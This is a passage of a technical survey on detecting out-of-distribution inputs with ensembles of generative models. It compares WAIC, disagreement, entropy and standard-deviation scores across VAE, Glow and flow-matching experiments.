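Nalisnick and colleagues defined the typicality test for the likelihoods of one model, whereas the expected log-likelihood uses an ensemble. Glazunov and Zarras computed their version of the expected log-likelihood from 200 sampled models. Yet they explain the typicality test's weak results by noting that it uses log-likelihoods directly, "without any ensembling", and add that the same applies to the expected log-likelihood. The second remark is correct if it means only that both scores are vulnerable to the likelihood problem.

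The expected log-likelihood L(x) keeps only the ensemble's average and discards the disagreement between models, which some other scores are based on. Inputs A and B in the earlier table both score −100, although the models' log-likelihoods agree for one and differ by up to 20 nats for the other. In their analysis of WAIC, Li and colleagues compare the ensemble with a single model whose log-likelihood equals the ensemble's mean, so any advantage over that model must come from the variance term.

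One can also combine the two ideas and run the typicality test on the averaged log-likelihood:

T(x) = | −L(x) − Ĥ |

where Ĥ is now the average of −L over in-distribution data. For a large ensemble, the individual errors disappear and T(x) becomes the distance between the shared part t(x) + c(x) and its in-distribution average. A shared error cancels only if it is the same for every input. Suppose an OOD input has a true log-density 300 nats below the in-distribution average, and a shared error that is 300 nats higher than for in-distribution inputs. T(x) is then close to zero, and adding models only brings it closer. Starting from log p̄(x) does not help, because that quantity contains the same shared part plus a bonus for disagreement.

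Averaging does reduce random variation in T(x), which could allow a slightly tighter threshold, but for images the benefit is probably tiny. In the earlier bell-curve calculation, the shift from CIFAR-10 to SVHN was about 1.7 standard deviations. If that shift is about 2,290 nats, the standard deviation of log-likelihood across photographs is around 1,350 nats. Even if each model's own errors added variation with a standard deviation of 200 nats, averaging five models would lower the total standard deviation only from about 1,365 to 1,353 nats. Most of the spread comes from real differences between photographs, such as plain or detailed backgrounds, which affect the log-likelihoods from every model in much the same way.

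## How do scores based on disagreement between models work?

The expected log-likelihood averages away the differences between an ensemble's models. A *variance-based ensemble score* measures those differences instead.

Every model in the ensemble has to give the training inputs high likelihood, so the models should also agree about new inputs of the same kind. Far from the training data, the training objective barely constrains the density at any particular point. Kirichenko and colleagues proved that two distributions can match on every training image and still differ enormously on a given OOD image. Models trained from different starting parameters should therefore disagree about OOD inputs. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato point out that perfect density estimators would all agree that an OOD input is unlikely. Real models disagree because the training data leave uncertainty about which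 parameters are right, which is called *epistemic uncertainty*.

Subtracting one model's log-likelihood from another's cancels the part that all the models share. The likelihood problem lies in that shared part, so a score that measures only disagreement avoids it. However, such a score works only if the models' individual errors are larger on OOD inputs, since a mistake that every model makes in the same way does not affect the score.

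Researchers already use this reasoning for classifiers. In experiments in *probly* (2026), an ensemble of ImageNet classifiers detected OOD images clearly better than a single classifier. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but the log-likelihoods that two generative models give to the same image can differ by hundreds of nats. This difference in scale affects which measure of disagreement works.

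### Four scores

*WAIC*, which Choi and colleagues proposed for OOD detection in 2018, subtracts the variance across models from the expected log-likelihood:

WAIC(x) = L(x) − Var[log pₖ(x)]

A low WAIC indicates an OOD input. Subtracting the variance penalises inputs whose log-likelihood varies widely between models. Watanabe introduced the criterion in 2010 to estimate the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato note that this justification assumes a fixed data distribution, an assumption that OOD inputs violate. Nalisnick and colleagues knew of no rigorous argument that WAIC should measure how well an input fits a model.

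Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's *disagreement score* (2019) first converts the likelihoods into weights that add up to 1:

wₖ = pₖ(x) / Σⱼ pⱼ(x)

D(x) = 1 / Σ wₖ²

If all K models give x the same likelihood, every weight is 1/K and D equals K. If one model's likelihood is much larger than the others', D is close to 1. Despite its name, the score is high when the models agree, so a low value indicates an OOD input.

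Glazunov and Zarras added two scores in 2022. One is the entropy of the same weights,

H_w(x) = −Σ wₖ log wₖ

which runs from 0, when one model has all the weight, to log K, when the models agree. The other is the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods,

s(x) = √[ Σ (log pₖ(x) − L(x))² / (K − 1) ]

which is high for OOD inputs and has no upper limit.

WAIC still depends on how high the likelihoods are, while the other three scores depend only on differences between the models' log-likelihoods. This helps them against Le Lan and Dinh's objection about coordinates. Re-expressing an image in another colour system adds the same number to every model's log-likelihood for that image, which changes WAIC because it includes the mean log-likelihood, but leaves the disagreement score, the entropy and the standard deviation unchanged.

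WAIC also mixes units, since it subtracts a variance in squared nats from a mean in nats. Dividing each log-likelihood by the number of dimensions d divides the mean by d but the variance by d², which removes nearly all of the variance's influence. Two research groups could therefore get opposite rankings from the same models if only one of them divides by d.

### A worked example

Suppose that five models score a familiar input and an OOD input, with invented log-likelihoods in nats.

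| | Familiar input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihoods | −1000, −1001, −999, −1000, −1000 | −900, −960, −930, −880, −980 |
| Expected log-likelihood | −1000 | −930 |
| Standard deviation | 0.7 | 41 |
| WAIC | −1000.5 | −2630 |
| Disagreement score (maximum 5) | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Entropy of the weights (maximum 1.61) | 1.42 | 0.00 |

The expected log-likelihood is 70 nats higher for the OOD input, but all four disagreement-based scores flag that input. In WAIC, the variance of 1,700 far outweighs the 70-nat difference. But if the inputs were 784-pixel images and the log-likelihoods were in nats per dimension, WAIC would be −1.28 for the familiar input and −1.19 for the OOD one, so it would wrongly rank the OOD input as more familiar.

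The weights are sensitive to very small differences in log-likelihood. For the familiar input, the third model is only one nat above most of the others, but it has 45% of the weight, which lowers D from 5 to 3.5. For the OOD input, the fourth model is 20 nats above the next highest, so its likelihood is about 485 million times as high and it has almost all the weight.

### Disagreement as a change in the posterior

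The weights also have a Bayesian meaning. If x were added to the training data, Bayes' rule would multiply each model's posterior probability by the likelihood that the model gives to x, then rescale the results to sum to 1. If the K models start with equal probabilities of 1/K, their new probabilities are the weights wₖ. A familiar input barely changes the probabilities, because the models have already learned from many similar inputs. An OOD input shifts probability towards the few models that give it a relatively high likelihood.

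Statisticians use such weights in *importance sampling*, which reuses samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another. D is the standard *effective sample size*, which estimates how many models drawn directly from the new posterior would be as useful as the K reweighted ones. In the example, the five models are as useful as 3.5 direct draws after adding the familiar input, but only one after adding the OOD input. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato connect this to *active learning*, where an algorithm chooses the new training examples that would be most informative for the model. Their detector uses the same idea to decide whether an input is unfamiliar.

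They also prove that D is highest when the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old posterior to the new one is lowest, and lowest when that divergence is highest, provided that no weight falls below a tiny positive minimum. The proof covers only these extremes, and the two measures can rank inputs between them differently. With three models, weights of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001 give D = 2.0 and a divergence of 1.67 nats, while weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give D = 1.5 and a divergence of 0.51 nats. The second input is therefore more OOD according to D but less OOD according to the divergence.

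Estimated from the K models, this divergence is

−(1/K) Σ log(K wₖ) = log p̄(x) − L(x)

The right-hand side is the bonus for disagreement that makes the mean likelihood a poor OOD score, so it is a reasonable measure of disagreement. In the example, it is 0.2 nats for the familiar input and 48 nats for the OOD input. The divergence in the other direction, from the new posterior to the old, is log K − H_w(x), so the entropy score also measures a change in the posterior.

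### Why the weights saturate

The approximations below are a new calculation, not a result from the papers that proposed the scores. Suppose again that an input's log-likelihoods vary across models as a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. D can be rewritten as K times the squared mean likelihood divided by the mean squared likelihood. The mean likelihood is e^(m + s²/2), as before, and the mean squared likelihood is e^(2m + 2s²), so

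D ≈ K e^(2m + s²) / e^(2m + 2s²) = K e^(−s²)

For the entropy, substituting the definition of wₖ gives

H_w = log K + log p̄(x) − Σ wₖ log pₖ(x)

Weighting a normal distribution by its own likelihoods moves its mean from m to m + s². Therefore

H_w ≈ log K + (m + s²/2) − (m + s²) = log K − s²/2

Both formulas hold only while s is small. D cannot be less than 1, but its formula falls below 1 once s exceeds √(log K), which is 1.3 nats for five models and 2.3 nats for 200. The entropy formula becomes negative above 1.8 nats for five models and 3.3 nats for 200. Before s gets much larger than these values, one model has nearly all the weight, and both scores then stay near their minimum while the standard deviation keeps growing.

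*Particle filters*, which are used in weather forecasting and other fields, have the same problem. They weight many simulated states by how well each explains an observation, and *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (2008) describes how the weights collapse onto a single state in high dimensions. According to results summarised in *Conditions for successful data assimilation* (2013), the number of states needed to avoid collapse grows exponentially with the variance of the log-likelihood. If s is 40 nats, then, no feasible number of added models would prevent saturation in an image ensemble.

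A saturated score still contains some information. When log-likelihoods are normally distributed, *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) gives the ratio between the two largest weights as approximately

exp[s(Z₁ − Z₂)]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two largest of K standard Gaussian numbers. Beyond saturation, D and the entropy depend almost entirely on this gap between the top two models. The gap tends to grow with s but varies a great deal by chance. For a large ensemble it roughly follows an exponential distribution, so if s were three times as large for every OOD input as for every in-distribution one, the AUROC would be only about 75%. The standard deviation of 200 log-likelihoods would separate the same inputs almost perfectly.

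Rounding can destroy even this remaining information. The OOD input in the example has D ≈ 1.000000004, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, so its score ties with that of every other badly saturated input. Rounding affects the entropy less because floating-point numbers are spaced more closely near 0 than near 1.

For a CIFAR-10-sized image, 2.3 nats is about 0.001 bits per dimension. Bergamin and colleagues' two Glow models of clothing differed by about 11 nats per image, so separately trained image models could saturate the weights on ordinary inputs as well as OOD ones. Classifiers have a milder version of this problem. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) suggests comparing *logits*, a classifier's raw outputs, instead of the probabilities computed from them. Glazunov and Zarras similarly use the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods instead of comparing weights.

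### How to obtain an ensemble

The simplest method is to train K networks separately. Choi and colleagues trained five on the full dataset, each with different random starting parameters. Citing earlier work on stochastic gradient descent, they treat these networks as approximate samples from the posterior. Training time grows in proportion to K, so Li and colleagues regard about five models as the practical limit. However, their argument that WAIC should beat a single likelihood requires a very large ensemble. Five models also give a poor estimate of disagreement. If log-likelihoods are normally distributed, a variance estimate from five models has a typical error of 71%, compared with 10% from 200.

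The alternatives draw many models from one training process. *Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (SGHMC) treats a network's parameters as the position of a particle moving over a landscape, with height

U(θ) = −Σ log p(xₙ | θ) − log p(θ)

where θ is the parameter setting, the sum runs over the training inputs, and p(θ) is a prior distribution over parameters. Low ground corresponds to parameters that explain the data well. Momentum carries the particle across the landscape, so it does not settle at one minimum, and in the long run it visits each region about as often as the posterior requires. Each step uses a small batch of training data to estimate the slope. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato applied SGHMC to VAEs, replacing the intractable log-likelihood with its lower bound. They discarded the first pass through the training data and then saved a model after every further pass.

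In one version of the method, the sampled decoders share a single encoder. The other version also samples encoders, because a single encoder can produce confident but wrong estimates of the hidden variables behind an OOD input. Since the encoder affects the estimated likelihood, disagreement in this second version can come from the encoders as well as from the densities the decoders define.

*Bayes by Backprop* learns a mean and a standard deviation for each network weight instead of a single value. Drawing a random value for every weight then produces a new model. *Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian* (SWAG) fits a Gaussian to the weights from different stages of an ordinary training run, using their average and how much they varied. New models are then drawn from that Gaussian. Glazunov and Zarras estimated the variation from the last 40 passes through the data.

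They used all three sampling methods on VAE decoders and drew 200 models for each ensemble. Bayes by Backprop took up to five times as long to train as an ordinary VAE, SGHMC was somewhat faster, and SWAG added almost no training time. They estimated that even the slower methods take less time than training models separately once an ensemble needs more than five. Every method still computes K likelihoods for each new input. SWAG also draws its models from the region around a single training run, so they may miss disagreements that separate runs would reveal.

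### Choi and colleagues' results

Choi and colleagues tested WAIC with ensembles of five Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and five VAEs trained on FashionMNIST. The table compares WAIC's AUROC with that of a single model's likelihood.

| Trained on → tested on | Single likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 7.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 75.6% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10→ImageNet | 93.8% | 95.6% |
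| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-10 upside down | 50.6% | 50.4% |
| FashionMNIST→MNIST | 42.3% | 76.6% |
| FashionMNIST→Omniglot | 56.8% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST→NotMNIST | 92.0% | 98.7% |

WAIC also detected every image in a set that Choi and colleagues had altered to raise its likelihood. A single model almost always assigned these images higher likelihoods than in-distribution images. On credit card fraud, WAIC scored 94.7%, compared with 94.6% for a single model's likelihood.

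The FashionMNIST results warrant some caution. WAIC performed poorly in early experiments with VAEs trained on this dataset, until Choi and colleagues reduced the weight of the KL term in the training objective to a tenth. They discovered the problem by testing on OOD data, which a developer may not have.

They also applied the idea to generative adversarial networks, which have no usable likelihood. Such a network trains a *discriminator* to distinguish real images from generated ones, and they scored inputs by how much several discriminators disagreed. Compared with using one discriminator, this raised the result on FashionMNIST→MNIST from 45.1% to 87.1% but lowered it on CIFAR-10→SVHN from 68.3% to 62.3%.

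In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi and colleagues found WAIC's success puzzling. When they fitted ensembles of Gaussians to samples from a standard Gaussian, WAIC was highest at the centre, where real samples almost never fall. WAIC should therefore fail for the same reason as the likelihood.

A direct calculation makes the puzzle sharper. Suppose that each model is a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation in each dimension come from a different random sample of N inputs. For large N, the variance of the log-likelihood at x is approximately

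Σ (xᵢ⁴ + 1) / 2N

The variance of the log-likelihood across models is d/(2N) at the centre and about 2d/N for an in-distribution sample, so the models agree more about the centre. For the earlier OOD data with half the model's standard deviation, the variance is about 30% of its in-distribution value. Both parts of WAIC would then favour the OOD inputs. The models agree because a Gaussian has few parameters, and the training data fix them well enough to determine the density everywhere. The premise that models are free to disagree far from the data is therefore a claim about flexible networks and doesn't apply to all statistical models.

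Choi and colleagues' explanation is that SVHN is so different from CIFAR-10 that its likelihoods depend heavily on a network's starting parameters and settings. As evidence, they report that how far from the origin Glow placed images varied more between models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10.

### The failed replication

Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the CIFAR-10→SVHN result in 2019. They computed WAIC with five of their own Glow models, and the SVHN scores overlapped with the CIFAR-10 scores or were higher. Choi and colleagues had used a different optimiser and stopped training early based on held-out performance, but neither change affected the outcome when Nalisnick and colleagues tried it.

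*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) also reports a poor result for WAIC with models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. With five models, WAIC had an AUROC of 14.6%, compared with 9.5% for the plain likelihood. Song and colleagues found that WAIC improved on the likelihood, but the size of the improvement varied between types of model.

WAIC's sensitivity to small differences between models may explain part of the conflict. WAIC would reverse the 2018 Glow's gap of about 2,290 nats, on average, only if the variance across models were at least 2,290 higher for house numbers than for photographs. If the models all gave each photograph the same likelihood, that would require a standard deviation of 48 nats for house numbers, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. Doubling the standard deviation would raise the variance to more than 9,000, about four times the gap. Two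 groups could therefore train Glows of nearly equal quality and get opposite results. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a detector this sensitive to small differences between models is hard to rely on.

### Estimating disagreement from one model

A single trained network can provide an estimate of how much an ensemble would disagree. Let g and I be the gradient and the Fisher information matrix from the score test. If the parameters change by a small amount δ, the log-likelihood changes by about gᵀδ. A common approximation treats the posterior as a Gaussian around the trained parameters with covariance I⁻¹/N, where N is the number of training inputs. The variance of the log-likelihood across this posterior is then

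gᵀ I⁻¹ g / N

Apart from the constant N, this is the score-test statistic that Bergamin and colleagues combined with typicality. An ensemble should therefore disagree most about the inputs whose log-likelihoods are most sensitive to changes in the parameters.

Dauncey and colleagues compare such an input to an outlier that pulls a regression line towards itself. The full matrix for their 44-million-parameter Glow would take up about 7,700 terabytes, so they compute the squared length of the gradient separately for each layer. They fit a bell curve to the logarithm of each squared length on held-out data and flag inputs whose combination of lengths is improbable. Unlike a pure measure of disagreement, this method can also flag inputs with unusually small gradients.

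On single images, with a Glow trained on CelebA, the method scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.3% for the typicality test. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the scores were 87.5% and 86.0% on SVHN, and 51.6% and 36.8% on CelebA. The method beat typicality on most dataset pairs with Glow, but neither method was consistently better with diffusion models. Both did poorly with a VAE that generated low-quality images.

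*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Gupta, Meyer et al., 2026) uses Fisher information to estimate how uncertainty about a model's parameters affects a generated sample. Its method, *FLARE*, follows one sample through the steps that turn noise into data and adds up the effect of parameter uncertainty at each step. It holds the random noise fixed, because that noise would make samples vary even if the parameters were known exactly. To keep the Fisher information matrix manageable, FLARE uses a random selection of parameters from the whole network. Previous methods used only the last layer, which misses uncertainty from earlier layers.

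On a toy dataset of nine clusters, FLARE assigned high uncertainty to samples that the model had wrongly generated between clusters, while a last-layer version assigned them low uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues tested FLARE on filtering out bad samples of synthetic time series, which is a different task from deciding whether an input the model didn't generate is OOD. Like the gradient method of Dauncey and colleagues, FLARE accounts for only small changes to one trained network, so it cannot show how much a network trained from another starting point would differ.

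## Which scores do better when they are tested side by side?

Two studies, from 2019 and 2022, compared typicality, WAIC and disagreement scores on the same kind of VAE, and the disagreement scores did best by a wide margin in both. A 2026 experiment with flow-matching models found little useful disagreement on one of the same dataset pairs, so the earlier results may not carry over to newer models.

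### Disagreement against the other scores

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato used convolutional VAEs for every score so that differences in architecture would not affect the comparison. They compared both SGHMC versions of their disagreement score with other scores, including the log-likelihood of one VAE, typicality on single images, and WAIC with five separately trained VAEs. They also included a likelihood ratio between the VAE and a second one trained on images in which noise had replaced 15% or 20% of the pixels.

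Two of the three tests used familiar dataset pairs. In the third, the VAE was trained on eight of the ten FashionMNIST categories, and the other two served as OOD data. The table shows the AUROCs, with the last column averaged over five choices of the two held-out categories.

| Score | FashionMNIST→MNIST | SVHN→CIFAR-10 | Held-out clothing categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, encoders and decoders sampled | 92.1% | 81.4% | 68.3% |
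| Disagreement, only decoders sampled | 90.4% | 80.7% | 69.3% |
| Log-likelihood | 55.7% | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 61.7% | 57.0% | 56.0% |
| Typicality | 48.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% |
| WAIC | 54.1% | 29.3% | 44.6% |

Typicality scored below 50% in all three tests, worse than the plain likelihood it is meant to correct. Disagreement scored well above the others in all three, but it did much worse on new kinds of clothing than on digits. With sampled encoders and a threshold that classified 80% of one group correctly, disagreement misclassified 8% of the other group in the digit test and 56% in the clothing test.

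Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato suggest that sampling encoders helps when the OOD data are very different from the training data, while a single encoder generalises better to similar data. But the two versions differ by at most 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance variation between training runs.

The choice of tests somewhat favoured disagreement. Unlike Nalisnick and colleagues, they found that their VAE's likelihood did poorly on SVHN→CIFAR-10 and decently in the opposite direction, and they reported only the direction where it did poorly. They also noted that the typicality test's inventors focused on batches.

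WAIC's AUROC on SVHN→CIFAR-10 was only 29.3%. The average of its five log-likelihoods should rank images roughly as one log-likelihood does, which would give an AUROC near 57%. WAIC probably fell so far below that because the five separately trained VAEs disagreed more about the house numbers they had trained on than about the unfamiliar photographs, which made their disagreement misleading. Disagreement among SGHMC samples did detect the photographs, but that score also uses a different formula, so we can't tell from the table whether the ensemble or the formula made the difference.

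### Six scores on the same ensembles

Glazunov and Zarras removed this ambiguity by computing every ensemble score from the same 200 sampled decoders. They trained VAEs on four datasets and tested both dataset pairs in both directions, using Bayes by Backprop, SGHMC and SWAG in turn. Each test used 5,120 images from each dataset. The table gives the AUROCs for Bayes by Backprop. The first row keeps their label, but their formula for that score gives the mean likelihood.

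| Score | FashionMNIST→MNIST | MNIST→FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10→SVHN | SVHN→CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log-likelihood | 40.4% | 100.0% | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Typicality | 40.5% | 100.0% | 63.7% | 44.6% |
| WAIC | 59.5% | 100.0% | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Disagreement score | 96.4% | 99.0% | 81.2% | 85.2% |
| Entropy of the weights | 98.0% | 99.4% | 84.8% | 87.8% |
| Standard deviation | 99.6% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

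SGHMC gave nearly the same picture, with no AUROC more than four percentage points away. The standard deviation did best on SVHN→CIFAR-10, at 94.7%.

With MNIST as the training data, every score reached about 99% or more. With the datasets swapped, the expected log-likelihood and typicality both fell to about 40%. Glazunov and Zarras ran every pair both ways to expose this kind of bias, which tests with only MNIST as the training data would have missed.

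On all four pairs, and with both Bayes by Backprop and SGHMC, the standard deviation did best of the three pure measures of disagreement, followed by the entropy and then the disagreement score. Saturation of the weights, which does not affect the standard deviation, would produce this order.

These results also partly replicate the earlier study. When SGHMC was used to sample only the decoders, the disagreement score reached 95.3% on FashionMNIST→MNIST and 85.3% on SVHN→CIFAR-10, both about five points above the 2019 figures. Both groups used the same implementation of the sampler, so the replication is not fully independent.

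### Why typicality did so badly on VAEs

The VAEs' likelihoods gave AUROCs of 40% to 60% on three of the four pairs, which suggests that the two groups' likelihoods overlap heavily. A two-sided threshold would then separate them poorly.

On SVHN→CIFAR-10, typicality scored 95.4% with the flow-matching model of Bomatter and colleagues but between 39% and 45% with the VAEs in the two studies. The flow's plain likelihood scored 98.0% on that pair, more than any of the VAE ensemble scores. The VAE studies therefore show that disagreement is the better score for these particular VAEs, but they are much weaker evidence about which combination of model and score is best.

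### Does the average drown out the disagreement in WAIC?

WAIC includes the variance across models, yet in the table it did far worse than the standard deviation. Glazunov and Zarras blame the average in its formula. They argue that log-likelihoods differ so much from image to image that these differences outweigh the variation between models for any one image. They add that complex training data make this worse, since likelihoods varied at least twice as much for FashionMNIST as for MNIST.

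If this is right, WAIC should behave almost like the expected log-likelihood on complex data, and it did with Bayes by Backprop and SGHMC. On CIFAR-10→SVHN, WAIC scored within two points of the expected log-likelihood and about 30 points below the standard deviation. On the simpler FashionMNIST images, the variance had more influence and raised WAIC 15 to 19 points above the expected log-likelihood.

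The SWAG results contradict the explanation.

| Score, with SWAG | FashionMNIST→MNIST | MNIST→FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10→SVHN | SVHN→CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log-likelihood | 25.1% | 96.8% | 60.3% | 59.0% |
| Typicality | 56.4% | 94.9% | 64.9% | 44.3% |
| WAIC | 19.9% | 80.4% | 64.3% | 62.8% |
| Disagreement score | 80.0% | 94.9% | 73.3% | 77.6% |
| Entropy of the weights | 82.5% | 95.7% | 76.5% | 80.0% |
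| Standard deviation | 19.9% | 80.4% | 71.3% | 59.3% |

WAIC and the standard deviation have the same AUROC to two decimal places on both greyscale pairs, 19.90% on one and 80.37% on the other. This suggests that they ranked the images almost identically, probably because the variance in WAIC outweighed the average. The two scores differ on the study's other two accuracy measures, but identical rankings could still produce different values there, because those measures depend on which group counts as positive and the two scores point in opposite directions.

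Both outcomes are possible because WAIC subtracts the variance of the models' log-likelihoods from their average. If the log-likelihoods for an image have a standard deviation of 5 nats, WAIC subtracts 25, which hardly matters when images differ by hundreds of nats. If the standard deviation is 200 nats, WAIC subtracts 40,000, and the average has little effect on the score. The balance between the two terms depends on how much the models produced by the sampling method differ, so WAIC can amount to a different score for each ensemble.

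### When the standard deviation tracks the kind of image

The standard deviation scored 99.6% with Bayes by Backprop but only 19.9% with SWAG on the same dataset pair. Glazunov and Zarras conclude that variation between models is a persistent signal across all their VAEs and datasets, but the SWAG result is a clear exception.

The two greyscale AUROCs show that the SWAG models disagreed more about clothing than about digits, whether or not they had trained on clothing. When the VAE had trained on clothing, the digits had the larger standard deviation in only 20% of pairs, so the clothing had the larger one in 80%. The clothing's share was also 80% when the VAE had trained on digits. The standard deviation seems to have measured something about the images, perhaps their complexity, and not how unfamiliar they were. Likelihood has the same problem, because one dataset scores higher whichever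 one the model learned.

It may seem odd that the entropy and the disagreement score still worked, since they use the same 200 log-likelihoods. A few bad models could explain the difference. Suppose that five models give these log-likelihoods in nats:

| | Familiar clothing | Unfamiliar digit |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihoods | −300, −301, −302, −600, −900 | −200, −220, −240, −260, −280 |
| Standard deviation | 268 | 32 |
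| Disagreement score (maximum 5) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Two of the models fit clothing very badly, which inflates the standard deviation for the familiar image. The disagreement score gives those two models almost no weight, so it effectively compares only the best three, which assign the clothing nearly equal likelihoods. As a result, the disagreement score correctly ranks the digit as more OOD than the clothing, while the standard deviation ranks them in the wrong order. SWAG's random draws could easily include some poor models. This example is only a possible explanation, because AUROCs don't show how the individual log-likelihoods were distributed.

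If it is correct, a more robust measure of spread than the standard deviation is needed when some sampled models are bad. The interquartile range of the log-likelihoods would ignore a few extreme models without saturating as the weights do. A developer could also check how well each sampled model fits held-out in-distribution data, which requires no OOD examples.

### Five flow-matching models

The VAE results depend on unfamiliar images producing more disagreement. In May 2026, Bomatter and colleagues tested this with their ensemble of five flow-matching models, comparing WAIC with scores that need only one model.

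| Trained on → tested on | Log-likelihood | Typicality | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 10.5% | 79.0% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 49.6% | 42.1% | 45.0% |
| SVHN→CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.5% |
| SVHN→CelebA | 99.9% | 99.5% | 73.6% |
| CelebA→CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 68.8% | 60.9% |
| CelebA→SVHN | 17.9% | 65.6% | 44.9% |

WAIC did worse than single-model typicality on five of the six pairs, although it needed five models instead of one. It scored 33.2% on CIFAR-10→SVHN, where Choi and colleagues had reported 100% with five Glow models.

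To find out why, Bomatter and colleagues plotted the variance of the five log-likelihoods that the ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 assigned to each CIFAR-10 and SVHN test image. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so for this pair the variance carried little information about which images were unfamiliar, although all the disagreement scores rely on it for that information.

The AUROCs are consistent with that finding, since WAIC's is closer to 50% than the log-likelihood's on five of the six pairs. Subtracting a variance unrelated to familiarity would have this effect because it makes the ranking more random, which raises the AUROC of a reversed ranking (such as 10.5%) and lowers that of a good one (such as 98.0%).

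Bomatter and colleagues suspect that flow matching gives much more stable likelihoods than Glow. The likelihoods may vary less than Glow's, but their variance can't have been negligible. Otherwise, WAIC would have ranked images almost exactly as the average log-likelihood does, and SVHN→CIFAR-10 would probably have stayed near 98%. As with the Glows, differences that look tiny in bits per dimension could still produce enough variance to disrupt WAIC. Random estimates of the divergence, which are common with these models, could also add variance unrelated to what the models have learned.

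They give no AUROC for the variance alone and did not test the disagreement score or the entropy. The standard deviation ranks inputs exactly as the variance does, so the overlap suggests that the standard deviation would also have done poorly on CIFAR-10→SVHN with these five models.

Five models may still be too few to show a modest difference. Suppose the log-likelihoods vary normally across models, and the true standard deviation is 20% larger for every OOD image than for every in-distribution one. Ranking images by the variance of five models would then give an AUROC of only 63%, because each variance estimate is noisy. With 200 models, the AUROC would exceed 99%. If the OOD standard deviation were twice the in-distribution one, five models would be enough to reach 90%. The overlap is therefore good evidence against a large, consistent difference of the kind the VAE ensembles showed,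 but not against a small one. A small difference would have little practical use if detecting it required hundreds of separately trained models.

### Does disagreement fade with more data?

In July 2025, Li and colleagues, whose objections to typicality were discussed earlier, argued more generally against using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection. More training data reduce this uncertainty. With unlimited data, the posterior would shrink to a single model and all members of the ensemble would give the same result for every input, but OOD inputs would still exist. They conclude that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty cannot determine whether an input is OOD.

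Their argument and experiment concern classifiers. For a classifier, total uncertainty about the class splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + disagreement between models

The first part on the right is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which remains no matter how much data one collects, for instance because an image shows two objects. The second part is *epistemic* uncertainty.

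Li and colleagues trained a final layer to classify images as aeroplanes, dogs or trucks, using features from a network trained on ImageNet. They approximated the posterior over that layer's parameters with a Gaussian. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and OOD detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single model.

The experiment is weaker evidence about pure disagreement scores than it may seem, because its score was the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. As the epistemic part shrinks, the score increasingly reflects the aleatoric part. WAIC has the same weakness, since its average remains while its variance disappears.

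A score that measures only disagreement may not have this problem. In the approximation used earlier to estimate disagreement from one model, the variance of the log-likelihood is inversely proportional to the number of training inputs. A hundred times as much data would cut the standard deviation to a tenth for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same until the differences became too small to measure. Less disagreement could even help the entropy and the disagreement score by reducing saturation. However, the approximation covers only small changes around one solution.

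Unlimited data is also less of a problem for generative models. A sufficiently flexible model would converge to the true distribution, and if that distribution gave house numbers zero density, the plain likelihood would detect them without an ensemble. The difficult case is an error that all the models share and that no amount of data corrects, because neither the likelihood nor disagreement between the models would reveal it.

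Results from other tasks suggest that epistemic uncertainty can be useful even when it is small. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that label every pixel of an image. Epistemic uncertainty was much smaller than aleatoric uncertainty for nearly all the models, yet ensembles were the best at OOD detection. In *probly*, the advantage of classifier ensembles came from images far from the training data, such as close-ups of textures. These results are for label predictions, so they do not show that the likelihoods of generative models vary in a useful way.

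Uncertainty about labels can also miss unfamiliar data. In the EEG benchmark of Bomatter and Gouk, a single classifier's confidence was close to useless for detecting recordings sampled at 125 Hz instead of 100 Hz, with an AUROC of 51.7%. The same confidence predicted mistakes well on normal recordings, where rejecting the least certain 12% raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%. These results support Li and colleagues' distinction between being unsure of a label and facing unfamiliar data, but they don't test disagreement between classifiers, because only one was involved.

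### Other recent comparisons

Ensembles of flow-matching models have done better when the score compared their outputs instead of their likelihoods. In *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) trained three models to forecast surface temperatures six hours ahead, then inserted artificial hot spots into historically cold regions of the input maps. The variance between the three forecasts detected the altered maps with an AUROC of 86.3%, compared with 51.2% for the likelihood.

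The same approach reached only 68.8% on an artificial task in which the models predicted movement along a spiral and had to recognise starting points away from it. The forecasting result also varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points over three repetitions. Tsakonas and colleagues did not use the ensemble for open-ended image generation, where one valid input can have many correct outputs, so variance is normal.

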